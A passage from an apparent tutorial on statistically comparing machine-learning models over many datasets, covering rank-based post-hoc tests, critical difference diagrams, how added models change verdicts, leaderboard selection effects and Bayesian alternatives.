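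The same 14 rows of results thus give zero, one or two significant pairs, depending on the question and the correction, so a researcher must choose the question before seeing the scores. Someone who makes the plain version the control after noticing that it has the worst average rank has in effect searched all six pairs. If four models were equally good and the researcher always chose the worst-ranked one as the control, the Bonferroni–Dunn test would give a false positive in about 8% of studies instead of at most 5%. With ten models, the figure would be about 15%.

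### Reading a critical difference diagram

Demšar also introduced the critical difference diagram, a compact plot of the average ranks and the post-hoc test results. Each model is marked at its average rank on a horizontal axis, with the worst rank on the left and the best on the right. A short bar above the axis shows the critical difference, and thick lines below the axis join groups of models that do not differ significantly. When all models are compared with a control, the diagram instead marks an interval of one critical difference on either side of the control, and every model outside that interval differs significantly from it.

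For the four trees at the 10% level, one line joins the three tuned versions, and another joins the version with tuned cf to the plain one. The version with tuned cf is therefore on both lines, but the data are insufficient to determine which group it belongs to. Demšar calls it "statistical nonsense" to conclude that it belongs to both, because a model can't be equal to two models that differ from each other.

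A line therefore means that the test did not detect a difference between the models, which is no evidence that they perform equally well. The plain version and the version with tuned cf are 0.25 apart in average rank. With a critical difference of 1.25 at the 5% level, the data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about 1.5 ranks in favour of tuning to 1.0 against it. The absence of a line does not prove that one model is noticeably better, since the diagram shows ranks and not scores.

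Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues (2023), in *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation*, call the diagram ubiquitous in research on classifying time series, and note that authors increasingly draw its lines using Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction instead of the Nemenyi test. In these diagrams, the positions come from the average ranks but the lines come from the Wilcoxon tests, so two models can be far apart and joined, or close together and not joined. Lines can overlap even with many datasets. In an example with five time-series classifiers on 108 datasets, one line joins the first-placed MultiROCKET to H-InceptionTime, and another joins H-InceptionTime to InceptionTime and ROCKET.

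Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, object that ranks hide large failures. In one of their invented examples, model A scores 0.95 against B's 0.50 on 20 datasets, and 0.94 against B's 0.95 on 20 others. A third model is always last, so A and B both have an average rank of 1.5, although most people would choose A. They propose multiplying each rank by a weight that grows as a model's score approaches the worst score on that dataset, which gives A an average of about 1.5 and B about 3.8. However, the weight has no upper limit. If B had scored 0.31 on the first 20 datasets, just above the third model's 0.30, its weight there would be 65, and a single such dataset could dominate its average. Demšar used ranks partly to protect against that kind of outlier.

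### The cost of comparing everything

With ten models on 15 datasets, two models' average ranks must differ by at least 3.5 (on a scale from 1 to 10) to be significantly different under the Nemenyi test at the 5% level. The table shows how this threshold grows with the number of models, for 15 datasets at the same significance level.

| Models | Pairs | Gap needed, all pairs (Nemenyi) | Gap needed, against a control (Bonferroni–Dunn) | Datasets needed relative to one planned comparison |
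|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 1.7 times |
| 7 | 21 | 2.33 | 2.08 | 2.3 times |
| 10 | 45 | 3.50 | 3.07 | 2.6 times |

The gap in ranks exaggerates the effect of adding models, because the scale also gets longer. The last column corrects for this by showing how many times as many datasets the Nemenyi test needs for the same z-value per dataset to be significant. Testing all 45 pairs takes about 2.6 times as many datasets as one planned comparison, and comparing nine models with a control takes about twice as many.

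The Nemenyi test can miss a difference that is consistent across every dataset. Suppose all 15 datasets rank the ten models in exactly the same order. The best model then beats the fourth-best on every dataset, and a sign test on that pair would give p = 0.00006. Their average ranks are 1 and 4, but the Nemenyi test does not find this gap of 3 significant. Its standard error assumes that every order of the models is equally likely, which is plainly untrue of these data.

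With few datasets, the Nemenyi test can detect only large differences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) compares seven ways of generating explanations on six datasets, using twelve measures. The Friedman test was significant for eleven of the measures, and the Nemenyi test that followed had a critical difference of 3.68 in average rank, on a scale from 1 to 7. It still separated template-based methods from those built on language models, because the difference between them was large. The critical difference shrinks with more datasets. *Robust Dual-Model Collaborative Random Vector Functional Link Network* (2026) also compares seven models, but on 37 datasets, where the formula gives a critical difference of 1.48, and it reports that its new model is significantly better than all six others.

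When models outnumber datasets, the usual approximations also become less accurate. Eisinga and colleagues derived the exact distribution of the difference between two models' rank sums. One of their examples compares 11 methods for analysing laboratory measurements on four performance indicators. After correction for the 55 pairs, one pair differs significantly under the normal approximation and four do under the exact calculation. They concede that the four indicators may not be independent, which would undermine both results. The exact method can also handle missing scores, which the usual formulas cannot. In another example, two of 12 methods had no score on one of ten datasets, and the original study dropped that dataset for all the methods. Keeping the available ranks lowered the uncorrected p-value for one pair from 0.016 to 0.003.

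### A significant omnibus test is not enough

Some researchers run the omnibus test first and, if it is significant, test the pairs without any correction. They reason that if all the models are equal, the omnibus test will be significant only 5% of the time, so false positives can't exceed that rate.

This protection disappears once one model really differs. Suppose nine models are equally good and the tenth is a weak baseline. With enough datasets, the omnibus test will nearly always be significant, correctly. The researcher then runs 36 uncorrected tests among the nine equal models and finds at least one spurious difference in about 57% of studies. With four models, three of them equal, the figure is 12%. The protection holds only with three models, because if one differs, only one equal pair remains.

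Eisinga and colleagues make the same point about the popular Conover test, which follows a significant Friedman test with uncorrected t-tests on the ranks. They quote its inventors, who called the result "merely a convenient yardstick for separating some treatments from others". Holm's method, applied to valid p-values for the pairs, limits the family-wise error rate whether or not an omnibus test comes first.

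### Stronger tests for all pairs

Sometimes every pair of models matters, as in a review that compares existing methods without proposing a new one. García and Herrera (2008), in *An Extension on “Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets”*, looked for procedures that lose less power in that situation. They point out that testing against one control after another loses control of the family-wise error rate.

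The improvements use the logical dependence between hypotheses about pairs. If A differs from B, then C cannot equal both, so three models can never have exactly two equal pairs. Shaffer's procedure builds this into Holm's method. Five models form ten pairs. Once the researcher has rejected equality for one pair, at most six can still be equal, which happens when four models are the same and the fifth differs. Shaffer's procedure therefore compares the second-smallest p-value with 0.05/6 rather than Holm's 0.05/9.

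The Bergmann–Hommel procedure lists every set of pairs that could be equal while all other pairs differ. It declares a pair different only if it rejects every set containing that pair. It rejects a set when the smallest p-value in it is at most 0.05 divided by the number of pairs in the set. Five models have 51 sets to check and nine have 21,146, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the number of models.

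García and Herrera tested the procedures on five classifiers and 30 datasets. The average ranks were 2.10 for C4.5, 2.20 for naive Bayes, 3.12 for CN2 (which learns if-then rules), 3.25 for a nearest-neighbour method and 4.33 for a kernel method, which classifies items by the density of training examples around them. The Friedman statistic was 39.6, and the Iman–Davenport value was 14.3, far above its critical value of 2.45. The table gives p-values adjusted for the number of tests, so they can be compared directly with 0.05.

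| Pair | Uncorrected p | Nemenyi | Holm | Shaffer | Bergmann–Hommel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5, kernel | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Naive Bayes, kernel | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| CN2, kernel | 0.003 | 0.029 | 0.023 | 0.017 | 0.012 |
| C4.5, nearest neighbour | 0.005 | 0.049 | 0.034 | 0.029 | 0.029 |
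| Nearest neighbour, kernel | 0.008 | 0.080 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Naive Bayes, nearest neighbour | 0.010 | 0.101 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| C4.5, CN2 | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.038 |
| Naive Bayes, CN2 | 0.025 | 0.247 | 0.074 | 0.074 | 0.038 |
| Nearest neighbour, CN2 | 0.744 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C4.5, naive Bayes | 0.807 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Nemenyi test rejects the hypothesis of equal performance for four pairs of models, Holm's method for five, Shaffer's for six and the Bergmann–Hommel procedure for eight. García and Herrera run the Nemenyi test by multiplying each p-value by ten. This is slightly stricter than Demšar's version, but the critical difference of 1.11 gives the same four pairs.

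Three of the nearest-neighbour method's scores in this example almost certainly come from failed runs, which the paper does not mention. The method's accuracy is 9.8% on a dataset of ten handwritten digits, no better than guessing, while the kernel method reaches 98.6%. On the mushroom and ionosphere datasets, which have two classes each, the nearest-neighbour method scores 48.2% and 35.9%, worse than guessing. Its average rank of 3.25 includes last place on all three datasets. Without them, the same four differences are significant under all four procedures, those between the kernel method and each of the others. The next-smallest p-value, 0.0087, is just above the threshold of 0.0083.

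Each procedure always rejects every hypothesis that the simpler procedures in the table reject, and sometimes more. García and Herrera also tested the procedures on random sets of ten datasets drawn from a collection of fifty, and the Bergmann–Hommel procedure rejected most often, followed by Shaffer's. They advise against the Nemenyi test, strongly encourage Shaffer's procedure because it is hardly more difficult than Holm's, and reserve the Bergmann–Hommel procedure for cases where the differences are small. *Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025), for example, applies the Bergmann–Hommel procedure to the 21 pairs among seven algorithms.

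None of these procedures finds a significant difference between any two of the four trees. Each can reject a first hypothesis only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/6 = 0.0083, and the smallest p-value from the average ranks is 0.016. Logical relations between the pairs make only the later rejections easier.

### A published error in the Nemenyi test

Software makes these tests easy to run, but also easy to get wrong. In one study, researchers compared methods that use data from other projects to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. They tested 135 combinations of method and classifier on one collection of 62 datasets. In *Correction of "A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches"*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski (2017) explain that their code called a statistics package's function for the Nemenyi test and treated the results as average ranks,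 when they were actually z-values multiplied by √2.

Average ranks among 135 models run from 1 to 135, but the returned values could only run from 0 to about 27. The code compared these values with a threshold meant for ranks, so it grouped methods that it should have separated. Yuming Zhou of Nanjing University noticed the problem soon after the preprint appeared, because one method had a higher AUC than another on all three datasets of a collection but a lower rank score.

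The best method still ranked first after the correction, though its score on a scale from 0 to 1 fell from 1.0 to 0.917. Training on data from the same project, which the original study had ranked in the middle, became a close second. The researchers withdrew none of their main findings, but they now describe the evidence that training on other projects' data can work better than training on a project's own as far less conclusive.

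The corrected analysis seems to contain another error. Herbold and colleagues give the critical difference for 135 models and 62 datasets as about 1.26, but by their own formula the standard error alone is √(135 × 136 / (6 × 62)) = 7.03, and the critical difference is about 31. They start a new group wherever two neighbouring methods in the ranking are more than one critical difference apart, so 135 ranks have room for at most five groups. The corrected table shows at least nine for AUC on this collection, so many of the groups they report as significantly different probably aren't.

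## Why can the verdict on two models depend on which others are included?

The Nemenyi test compares two models, A and B, by the gap between their average ranks, which can depend on the other models in the score table. Adding or dropping a third model can therefore change the verdict on A and B even though their scores stay the same. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, showed how this affects comparisons in machine learning. Statisticians had described the problem since the 1960s, but most textbooks left it out.

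### How other models change the gap

A model's rank on a dataset is one plus the number of models that beat it there. Without ties, the distance in rank between A and B on that dataset is one plus the number of models that fall between them. Averaged over all datasets, the gap is

R_A − R_B = (b − a) + Σ (c_A − c_B)

where b is the share of datasets on which B beats A, and a the share on which A beats B. The sum runs over every other model C, and c_A and c_B are the shares of datasets on which C beats A and B. A positive gap favours B. Each extra model adds its own term, which is zero only if that model beats A exactly as often as it beats B.

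The critical difference changes too. It grows with the number of models, however well or badly they score.

### A tie that becomes a significant difference

Benavoli and colleagues constructed a case with 20 datasets, on which the models have these accuracies:

| Datasets | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50 | 80 | 55 | 60 | 65 |
| 11 to 20 | 80 | 50 | 45 | 85 | 90 |

A and B each beat the other by 30 points on ten datasets, so the t-test, the Wilcoxon test and the sign test all give p = 1. In the five-model comparison, C, D and E fall between A and B on the ten datasets B wins, which puts B four places ahead there. No model falls between them on the ten datasets A wins, so A is only one place ahead. B's average rank is therefore better by (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5. This exceeds the Nemenyi test's critical difference of about 1.4, so the test finds B significantly better than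 A.

Researchers can easily change the verdict by accident. When they propose a new model, they often include weaker versions of it to show what each component contributes. On datasets where the new model beats an existing model B, the weaker versions tend to beat B too, so they rank between the two and widen the gap. On datasets where B wins, they rank below both and don't affect the gap. If the new model and B each win on 10 of 20 datasets, each weaker version that follows this pattern adds half a place to the new model's lead in average rank. Three such versions are enough for the Nemenyi test to find the new model significantly better than B.

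### A real difference that disappears

Extra models can also hide a difference. In another of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, the scores of A and B each vary across datasets with a standard deviation of 1, and B's average is 1.5 higher, so B beats A on about 86% of datasets. With 20 datasets, the sign test needs 15 wins to reach significance and has 94% power.

Adding C, D and E, whose averages are 5, 6 and 7 points above A's, barely changes the gap in average rank between A and B, because the new models beat both on almost every dataset and so rarely rank between them. But with five models, the required gap is 0.98, even without a correction for multiple comparisons. B must beat A on all 20 datasets to reach it, because 19 wins and one loss give a gap of only 0.9. Power falls to 4.6%. With the Nemenyi multiplier, the required gap is 1.36, so even 20 wins would not be enough.

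### Seven real models on 54 datasets

Benavoli and colleagues compared seven models on 54 datasets to see whether the problem arises in practice. Two of the models were naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes, a version that partly relaxes the assumption that features are independent. Hidden naive Bayes does better than naive Bayes on 37 datasets, does worse on 16 and ties on one, so its average rank is 0.39 better when only these two are ranked.

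Adding J48 and AODE to the comparison widens the gap to 0.76, mostly because AODE often ranks between the original two when hidden naive Bayes is ahead. That exceeds the 0.66 needed for significance among four models. Adding J48 and grafted J48 instead gives a gap of only 0.61, which is not significant.

Two of the other five models can be added to the comparison in ten ways, and the difference is significant in seven of them. With three models added, it is significant in nine of ten cases, and with four added, it is significant in three of five. For 17 of the 21 pairs of models, the verdict is the same whichever other models are included.

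The Nemenyi test can also exceed its nominal error rate when some models differ and others don't. Suppose A and B are equally good but erratic, and a steady model C always ranks between them. A and B are then two ranks apart on every dataset, with either one ahead, so their rank difference has a variance of 4, while the formula for three models assumes 2. With many datasets, the test would find a difference between A and B about 10% of the time instead of 5%.

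### Testing each pair on its own

Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing each pair of models with a Wilcoxon or sign test, then correcting for the number of pairs. They generally prefer the Wilcoxon test unless the differences between the models are clearly asymmetric. The Wilcoxon p-value depends only on the two models being compared. For naive Bayes and hidden naive Bayes it is 0.0002, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0083 for the six pairs among four models.

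Many time-series researchers have taken this advice, for example in *Simulated Data Experiments for Time Series Classification Part 1* (2017) and *Bake off redux* (2023), a large comparison of classifiers. *Beyond IID* (2026) compares 27 methods for tabular data on 142 datasets and finds that 260 of the 351 pairs differ significantly after Holm's correction. Some papers still use the Nemenyi test, such as *TabOmics* (2026), which introduces a model for biological measurements.

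### Holm's correction brings the other models back

The threshold for a pair's Wilcoxon p-value depends on which other models are included, although the p-value itself doesn't. Bonferroni's correction uses only the number of models to set the threshold. Holm's also depends on their performance, because it divides 0.05 by one plus the number of pairs with larger p-values. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues object that this makes pairwise verdicts unstable again.

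Their published p-values for five time-series classifiers on 108 datasets show this. MultiROCKET is more accurate than H-InceptionTime, with p = 0.0149. Three of the ten pairs have larger p-values (0.049, 0.155 and 0.745), so the threshold is 0.05/4 = 0.0125 and the difference is not significant. If we leave out InceptionTime, only one pair has a larger p-value, so the threshold rises to 0.025 and the same difference becomes significant. Leaving out ResNet instead does not change the threshold, because its p-values against the other four are all about 0.0001 or lower.

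Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues also measured how often verdicts change. They chose a core of four from 23 classifiers: DrCIF, HC2, Hydra and MultiROCKET. They then added each possible set of four companions from the other 19 in turn, 3,876 sets in all, and recorded which differences within the core were significant. Four different patterns appeared, for 1,876, 1,197, 680 and 123 sets, so even the most common pattern held for less than half of them.

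Two further demonstrations show how a researcher could exploit this. In one, replacing ResNet with STSF moves DrCIF ahead of InceptionTime in average rank and makes the difference significant. ResNet is a weaker relative of InceptionTime, and STSF of DrCIF, so the swap removes a model that helped InceptionTime's relative rank and adds one that helps DrCIF's. The other demonstration uses simulated weaker versions of DrCIF and TS-CHIEF, made by mixing their accuracies with those of a poorer classifier. Replacing the weakened TS-CHIEF with the weakened DrCIF again moves DrCIF ahead and makes its lead significant.

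Both demonstrations replace one of the other models with a different one. With Holm's correction, adding a model can only lower a pair's threshold or leave it unchanged, so a researcher would have to remove or replace a model to make a non-significant difference significant. The remedy therefore improves on the Nemenyi test, under which adding three weak versions of a model can turn an even split into a significant win.

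### The order of the models

Even without a significance test, the order of average ranks depends on which models are included. On the same 108 datasets, ROCKET beats H-InceptionTime on 51 and loses on 49, so it ranks first when only these two are compared. When all five classifiers are compared, H-InceptionTime is slightly ahead, with an average rank of 2.86 against 2.88.

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found the same effect among language models. They ranked 15 models on a benchmark's world-history questions by their average rank on accuracy, response time and answer length. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. After they added Llama 2, which is less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 came fourth and Claude 3 Opus fifth. Llama 2 is faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5. Such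 reversals occurred in 44 of the benchmark's 57 subjects.

If a majority vote decides between two models, no third model can affect the verdict, but the votes can form a circle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Arrow's theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950, shows that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. One of those conditions is that the order of two options must not depend on a third.

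Average ranks can also be harder to rig. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many datasets a developer would have to train a model on, in effect showing it the answers, to put it at the top of a leaderboard. On a leaderboard with 24 tasks and 4,507 models, the median model needed 22 tasks under the mean win rate, which gives the same order as average ranks when there are no ties. It needed 13 under average scores and 12 under majority votes. Memorising a dataset can add many points to a model's average score, but under average ranks the most it can gain is first place on that dataset.

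### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues propose replacing the critical difference diagram with a grid, the Multiple Comparison Matrix. Each cell compares the model in its row with the model in its column and holds three numbers: the average difference in score, the count of wins, ties and losses, and the Wilcoxon p-value without any correction. Colour shows the size of the average difference, and bold type marks p-values below 0.05. Authors who propose a new model can show only the rows for that model. Here are two rows from their example, with differences in percentage points:

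| | ROCKET | H-InceptionTime | InceptionTime | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET | +1.19; 63/10/35; p = 0.0023 | +1.27; 60/12/36; p = 0.0149 | +1.60; 65/9/34; p = 0.0008 | +4.43; 78/6/24; p ≤ 0.0001 |
| H-InceptionTime | −0.08; 49/8/51; p = 0.745 | | +0.33; 51/21/36; p = 0.049 | +3.16; 72/6/30; p ≤ 0.0001 |

Adding another model to the comparison changes none of these numbers. A reader can also see from them that H-InceptionTime leads InceptionTime by only a third of a point, which a diagram of ranks does not show.

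The matrix lists the models in order of average score, so adding or removing other models doesn't change their relative order either. But one dataset with a very large difference in scores can decide which of two models comes first, a weakness that Demšar's ranks avoid. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this weakness, and regard the p-values as descriptions of the results rather than predictions about new datasets.

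### Should the number of models count?

The matrix marks eight of the ten pairs among the five classifiers as significant, while Holm's correction leaves six. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues give several reasons for leaving out the correction. It reduces false positives but misses more real differences, and they see no reason to always treat false positives as the worse error. With the correction, two studies with identical scores for A and B can reach opposite verdicts on them because one study included more models. An author who wants to claim that a new model is "not significantly worse" than the best one can add models until the difference stops being significant. A full correction would also have to count every version that the researchers tried and discarded, which is hardly feasible.

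The complaint about padding is weaker than it looks, because such a claim is invalid with or without a correction. The complaint about discarded versions is correct, but it suggests that the usual corrections are too lenient. Suppose a researcher builds 20 versions exactly as good as a baseline and tests each against it at the 5% level. If chance affects each model's scores independently, at least one version will test as significantly better than the baseline about 21% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single version.

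*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulated two equally good systems that each tried a number of versions and reported the best score, measured on the same data used to pick the winner. On average, the reported score was 1.5 points too high with three versions and 4 points too high with 50. When both systems tried the same number of versions, each won about half the time. As the numbers became more unequal, the system that tried more versions won up to 94% of the comparisons. In another simulation, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that testing 20 versions privately and publishing the best one adds about 50 points to a score of around 1,200 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by users' votes.

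The same selection effect inflates the top score on any large leaderboard, even if nobody searches on purpose. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software tasks. Two models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, ranking all the models again each time, and estimated that this score was 0.9 points too high. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The researchers put 13 models in the leading group because the tasks cannot reliably separate them. The other 171 models matter when interpreting the top score, because the winner is likely to be luckier when more models compete.

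Whether other models matter to a comparison of A and B therefore depends on how the researcher chose the pair. If the researcher chose A and B in advance, the p-value for that pair needs no correction. If B was chosen as the best of 20 candidates, that selection is part of the reason B looks good.

Medical statisticians have had the same argument about trials that compare several treatments with one control group. *Correcting for multiple-testing in multi-arm trials* describes the view that no correction is needed, because nobody would correct if each treatment had its own trial. Others hold that a correction is needed for several doses of the same drug but not for distinct drugs. In machine learning, this second view would mean correcting for versions of one new model but not for unrelated competitors.

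Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler rule in *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing*. Researchers should correct if and only if they emphasize some results over others because of their small p-values, and they should correct for all the tests from which they selected those results. A company that tests three doses and recommends the one with a significant effect has to correct for three tests. If it only lists the three p-values, it doesn't have to correct, but then it can't use them to recommend a dose.

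This rule settles most of the dispute. A matrix that shows every pair in the same way needs no correction, but the Multiple Comparison Matrix prints cells with p-values below 0.05 in bold, and that emphasis calls for one. Authors who want to keep the bold type could base it on corrected p-values and still print the uncorrected ones in every cell. When developers choose a new model from many versions, a better solution is to score the chosen version on data they did not use to choose it. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, a method of this kind removed nearly all of the inflation.

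### Ranks that take account of size

Henderson and Fulcher (2026), in *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks*, avoid the critical difference diagram partly because its verdicts depend on which models are included, and partly because ranks ignore the size of the differences. Rajabinasab and colleagues try to solve the second problem while keeping the diagram, using a weighted ranking called MARS.

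For a model with score y on a dataset, the weight is

w = (best score − worst score) / (y − worst score)

The best model gets a weight of 1. The formula would divide by zero for the worst model, so that model's weight is the largest of the other weights plus the largest step between neighbouring weights. A model's MARS score is the average of its weighted ranks, and a lower score is better.

Rajabinasab and colleagues combine MARS with three tests. The first is a permutation test of whether any of the models differ. It shuffles the scores within each dataset, usually 10,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled MARS scores vary at least as much as the real ones. The second compares pairs of models, using as its threshold the Nemenyi critical difference multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the weighted ranks to the spread of ordinary ranks. The third is a set of Wilcoxon tests with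 Holm's correction, and they advise researchers to rely on the Wilcoxon tests when those tests reject a hypothesis.

Rajabinasab and colleagues tested MARS only on six invented score tables. One table has eight models and 40 datasets. Model A has a true accuracy of 92% and model D 85%, and each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, so A's average lead is about 16 times its standard error. The difference is significant in the Wilcoxon tests but not in MARS, although the two models' MARS scores are 1.53 and 5.25. MARS therefore fails to detect an obvious difference, which Rajabinasab and colleagues present as a sign that A and D may be very similar.

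MARS also makes the dependence on other models worse, because the weights come from the best and worst scores on each dataset. In another of the invented tables, A beats B on 30 datasets by 0.81 to 0.80, and B beats A on the other ten by 0.95 to 0.10. A third model, C, comes last everywhere, with 0.20 on the 30 datasets and 0.08 on the ten. The formula gives these results with and without C:

| | Average rank, A | Average rank, B | MARS score, A | MARS score, B |
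|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 1.25 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| A, B and C | 1.25 | 1.75 | 22.5 | 1.8 |

Adding C does not affect the ordinary average ranks of A and B, but it reverses their order under MARS. Without C, A is the worst model on the ten datasets where it fails, and it gets a weight of 2 there. When C is included, A's score on those datasets is so close to C's that A's weight rises to 43.5. A researcher who uses MARS could therefore decide whether A or B comes first by including or leaving out a model that nobody would choose.

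## Is a statistically significant difference an improvement that matters?

Across 54 datasets, the grafted version of the J48 decision tree beats plain J48 with a Wilcoxon p-value below 0.001, but most of the differences in accuracy are smaller than one percentage point. Switching to the grafted version would therefore improve accuracy very little.

### How a p-value mixes size with the number of datasets

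The paired t-test shows the problem most plainly. Its statistic can be written as

t = √N × (average lead / standard deviation of the leads)

The second factor describes the models, but the first depends only on how many datasets the researcher collected. Suppose B's lead averages 0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 1 point across datasets. The p-value is then 0.66 on 20 datasets and 0.046 on 400. Conversely, the random forests' lead over logistic regression, which is very unlikely to be due to chance on 243 datasets, would give p = 0.16 on ten datasets with the same average and spread.

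*Time for a change* goes further and argues that no two models are ever exactly equally accurate. The null hypothesis is then practically always false, and rejecting it mainly shows that the researcher had enough data. This is a little overstated, because a significant result is also evidence about which model is more accurate, though it doesn't show that the difference is large enough to matter.

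A non-significant result is even less informative, because nearly identical p-values can come with quite different evidence that two models are equally good. Naive Bayes and AODE don't differ significantly on a dataset about hearing disorders (p = 0.62) or on one about breast cancer (p = 0.60). Practically all the cross-validation differences are within one point on the hearing data, but they are much more spread out on the cancer data. Calculated from the published averages and p-values, the probability that the true difference is below one point is about 90% for the hearing data and 70% for the cancer data.

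Demšar's view of significance tests changed. He recommended them in the 2006 paper, but acknowledged in its closing remarks that some statisticians reject them altogether. He discussed those objections at greater length in a 2008 workshop paper, and later co-wrote *Time for a change* with Benavoli, Corani and Zaffalon, which urges researchers to abandon the tests. Drummond and Japkowicz had similar doubts. In *Warning*, they compared machine learning's habit of statistical benchmarking to an addiction. They disagreed about the remedy, so they wrote much of the paper as a debate. One side wanted researchers to learn the tests properly, and the other thought the tests "act more to confuse than to clarify".

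### Three probabilities instead of one

*Time for a change* proposes Bayesian analysis instead. The researcher starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible difference is before seeing the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results to give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each difference is afterwards. Unlike a p-value, the posterior gives the probability that B is better than A.

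The researcher also chooses a region of practical equivalence, a range of differences too small to matter. The tutorial uses plus or minus one point of accuracy. The posterior then gives the probabilities that A is better by more than a point, that B is better by more than a point, and that the two are practically equivalent. On the unstored squash data, where AODE leads by 5.6 points with p = 0.30, these probabilities are 0.79 for AODE, 0.13 for naive Bayes and 0.09 for practical equivalence.

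A researcher can turn the probabilities into decisions by specifying how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. If it is 20 times as bad, a verdict is worthwhile only when one of the three probabilities exceeds 0.95. If it is five times as bad, the threshold is 0.80. A significance level has no such direct link to how bad a mistake is.

The tutorial applied this rule to every pair of five models on each of the 54 datasets, 540 comparisons in all:

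| Result of the ordinary test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

By this standard, 71% of the significant differences are also large enough to matter. The method can establish equivalence for 22% of the non-significant differences, but 40 of those 74 cases come from one pair, J48 and its grafted variant. For the other nine pairs, the rate is 12%.

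This analysis requires no new information. With the tutorial's prior, the posterior for a single dataset is exactly the distribution that the corrected t-test uses. The advantages are the region and a more natural interpretation of the result.

### The Bayesian signed-rank test

The tutorial's simpler method for comparing models across datasets is a Bayesian version of the Wilcoxon test, which needs only the average difference in performance between the two models on each dataset.

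1. Add one artificial dataset with a lead of zero, which represents the prior and counts half as much as a real one.
2. Draw random weights for all the datasets that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives every real dataset the same weight on average.
3. Form every pair of datasets, including each dataset paired with itself, and multiply the two weights. Add up these products separately for pairs whose average lead is above the region, inside it, or below it.
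4. Note which of the three totals is largest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times (150,000 in the tutorial). The probability reported for each outcome is the share of repetitions in which its total was largest.

For a region of plus or minus r, the total in favour of B is

θ_B = sum of w_i × w_j over all pairs i, j with z_i + z_j > 2r

where w_i is the weight of dataset i and z_i is B's lead on it.

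Here is one possible draw for the six text datasets from the beginning:

| Dataset | Lead of B | Weight in this draw |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | +2.5 | 0.10 |
| News topics | +1.0 | 0.30 |
| Spam | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Support tickets | +3.5 | 0.05 |
| Medical notes | +1.5 | 0.15 |
| Legal clauses | +2.0 | 0.10 |
| Artificial dataset | 0 | 0.05 |

B's average lead on news topics and medical notes is 1.25 points, so this pair counts for B. It adds 0.30 × 0.15 in each order, or 0.09 altogether. Over all pairs, the total is 0.44 for B and 0.56 for practical equivalence. Equivalence wins this draw because the draw happens to give a lot of weight to news and spam, where B does poorly. If the six real datasets had equal weights, B would win by 0.72 to 0.28.

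The random weights represent the chance involved in choosing datasets, since another sample might have contained more tasks like spam. But they can only reweight the leads that the researcher observed, so with six datasets, the method gives no weight to the possibility that B would fail badly on a seventh.

The table shows results for five pairs of models on the 54 datasets. Each cell in the last two columns gives the probabilities that the first model is practically better, that the two are equivalent, and that the second is practically better. The last column comes from the hierarchical model described below.

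| Models | Wilcoxon p | Bayesian signed-rank test | Hierarchical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| J48, grafted J48 | below 0.001 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Naive Bayes, AODE | 0.0000016 | 0.00 / 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.28 / 0.72 |
| AODE, hidden naive Bayes | 0.654 | 0.00 / 0.96 / 0.04 | 0.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| AODE, J48 | 0.077 | 0.91 / 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.46 / 0.51 / 0.03 |
| Naive Bayes, J48 | 0.463 | 0.23 / 0.00 / 0.77 | 0.20 / 0.01 / 0.79 |

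The first two rows have tiny p-values but lead to opposite practical conclusions. J48 and its grafted variant are practically equivalent with a probability that rounds to 1.000, while AODE is practically better than naive Bayes with probability about 0.90. The third row has a non-significant p-value but strong evidence of equivalence, which the Wilcoxon test could not have provided.

### What the 0.90 means

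With equal weights, the published differences put AODE ahead by more than a point in 58% of pairs, inside the region in 39%, and behind in 3%. The 0.90 is the probability that the first of these shares is the largest. It doesn't mean that AODE will lead by more than a point on 90% of new datasets.

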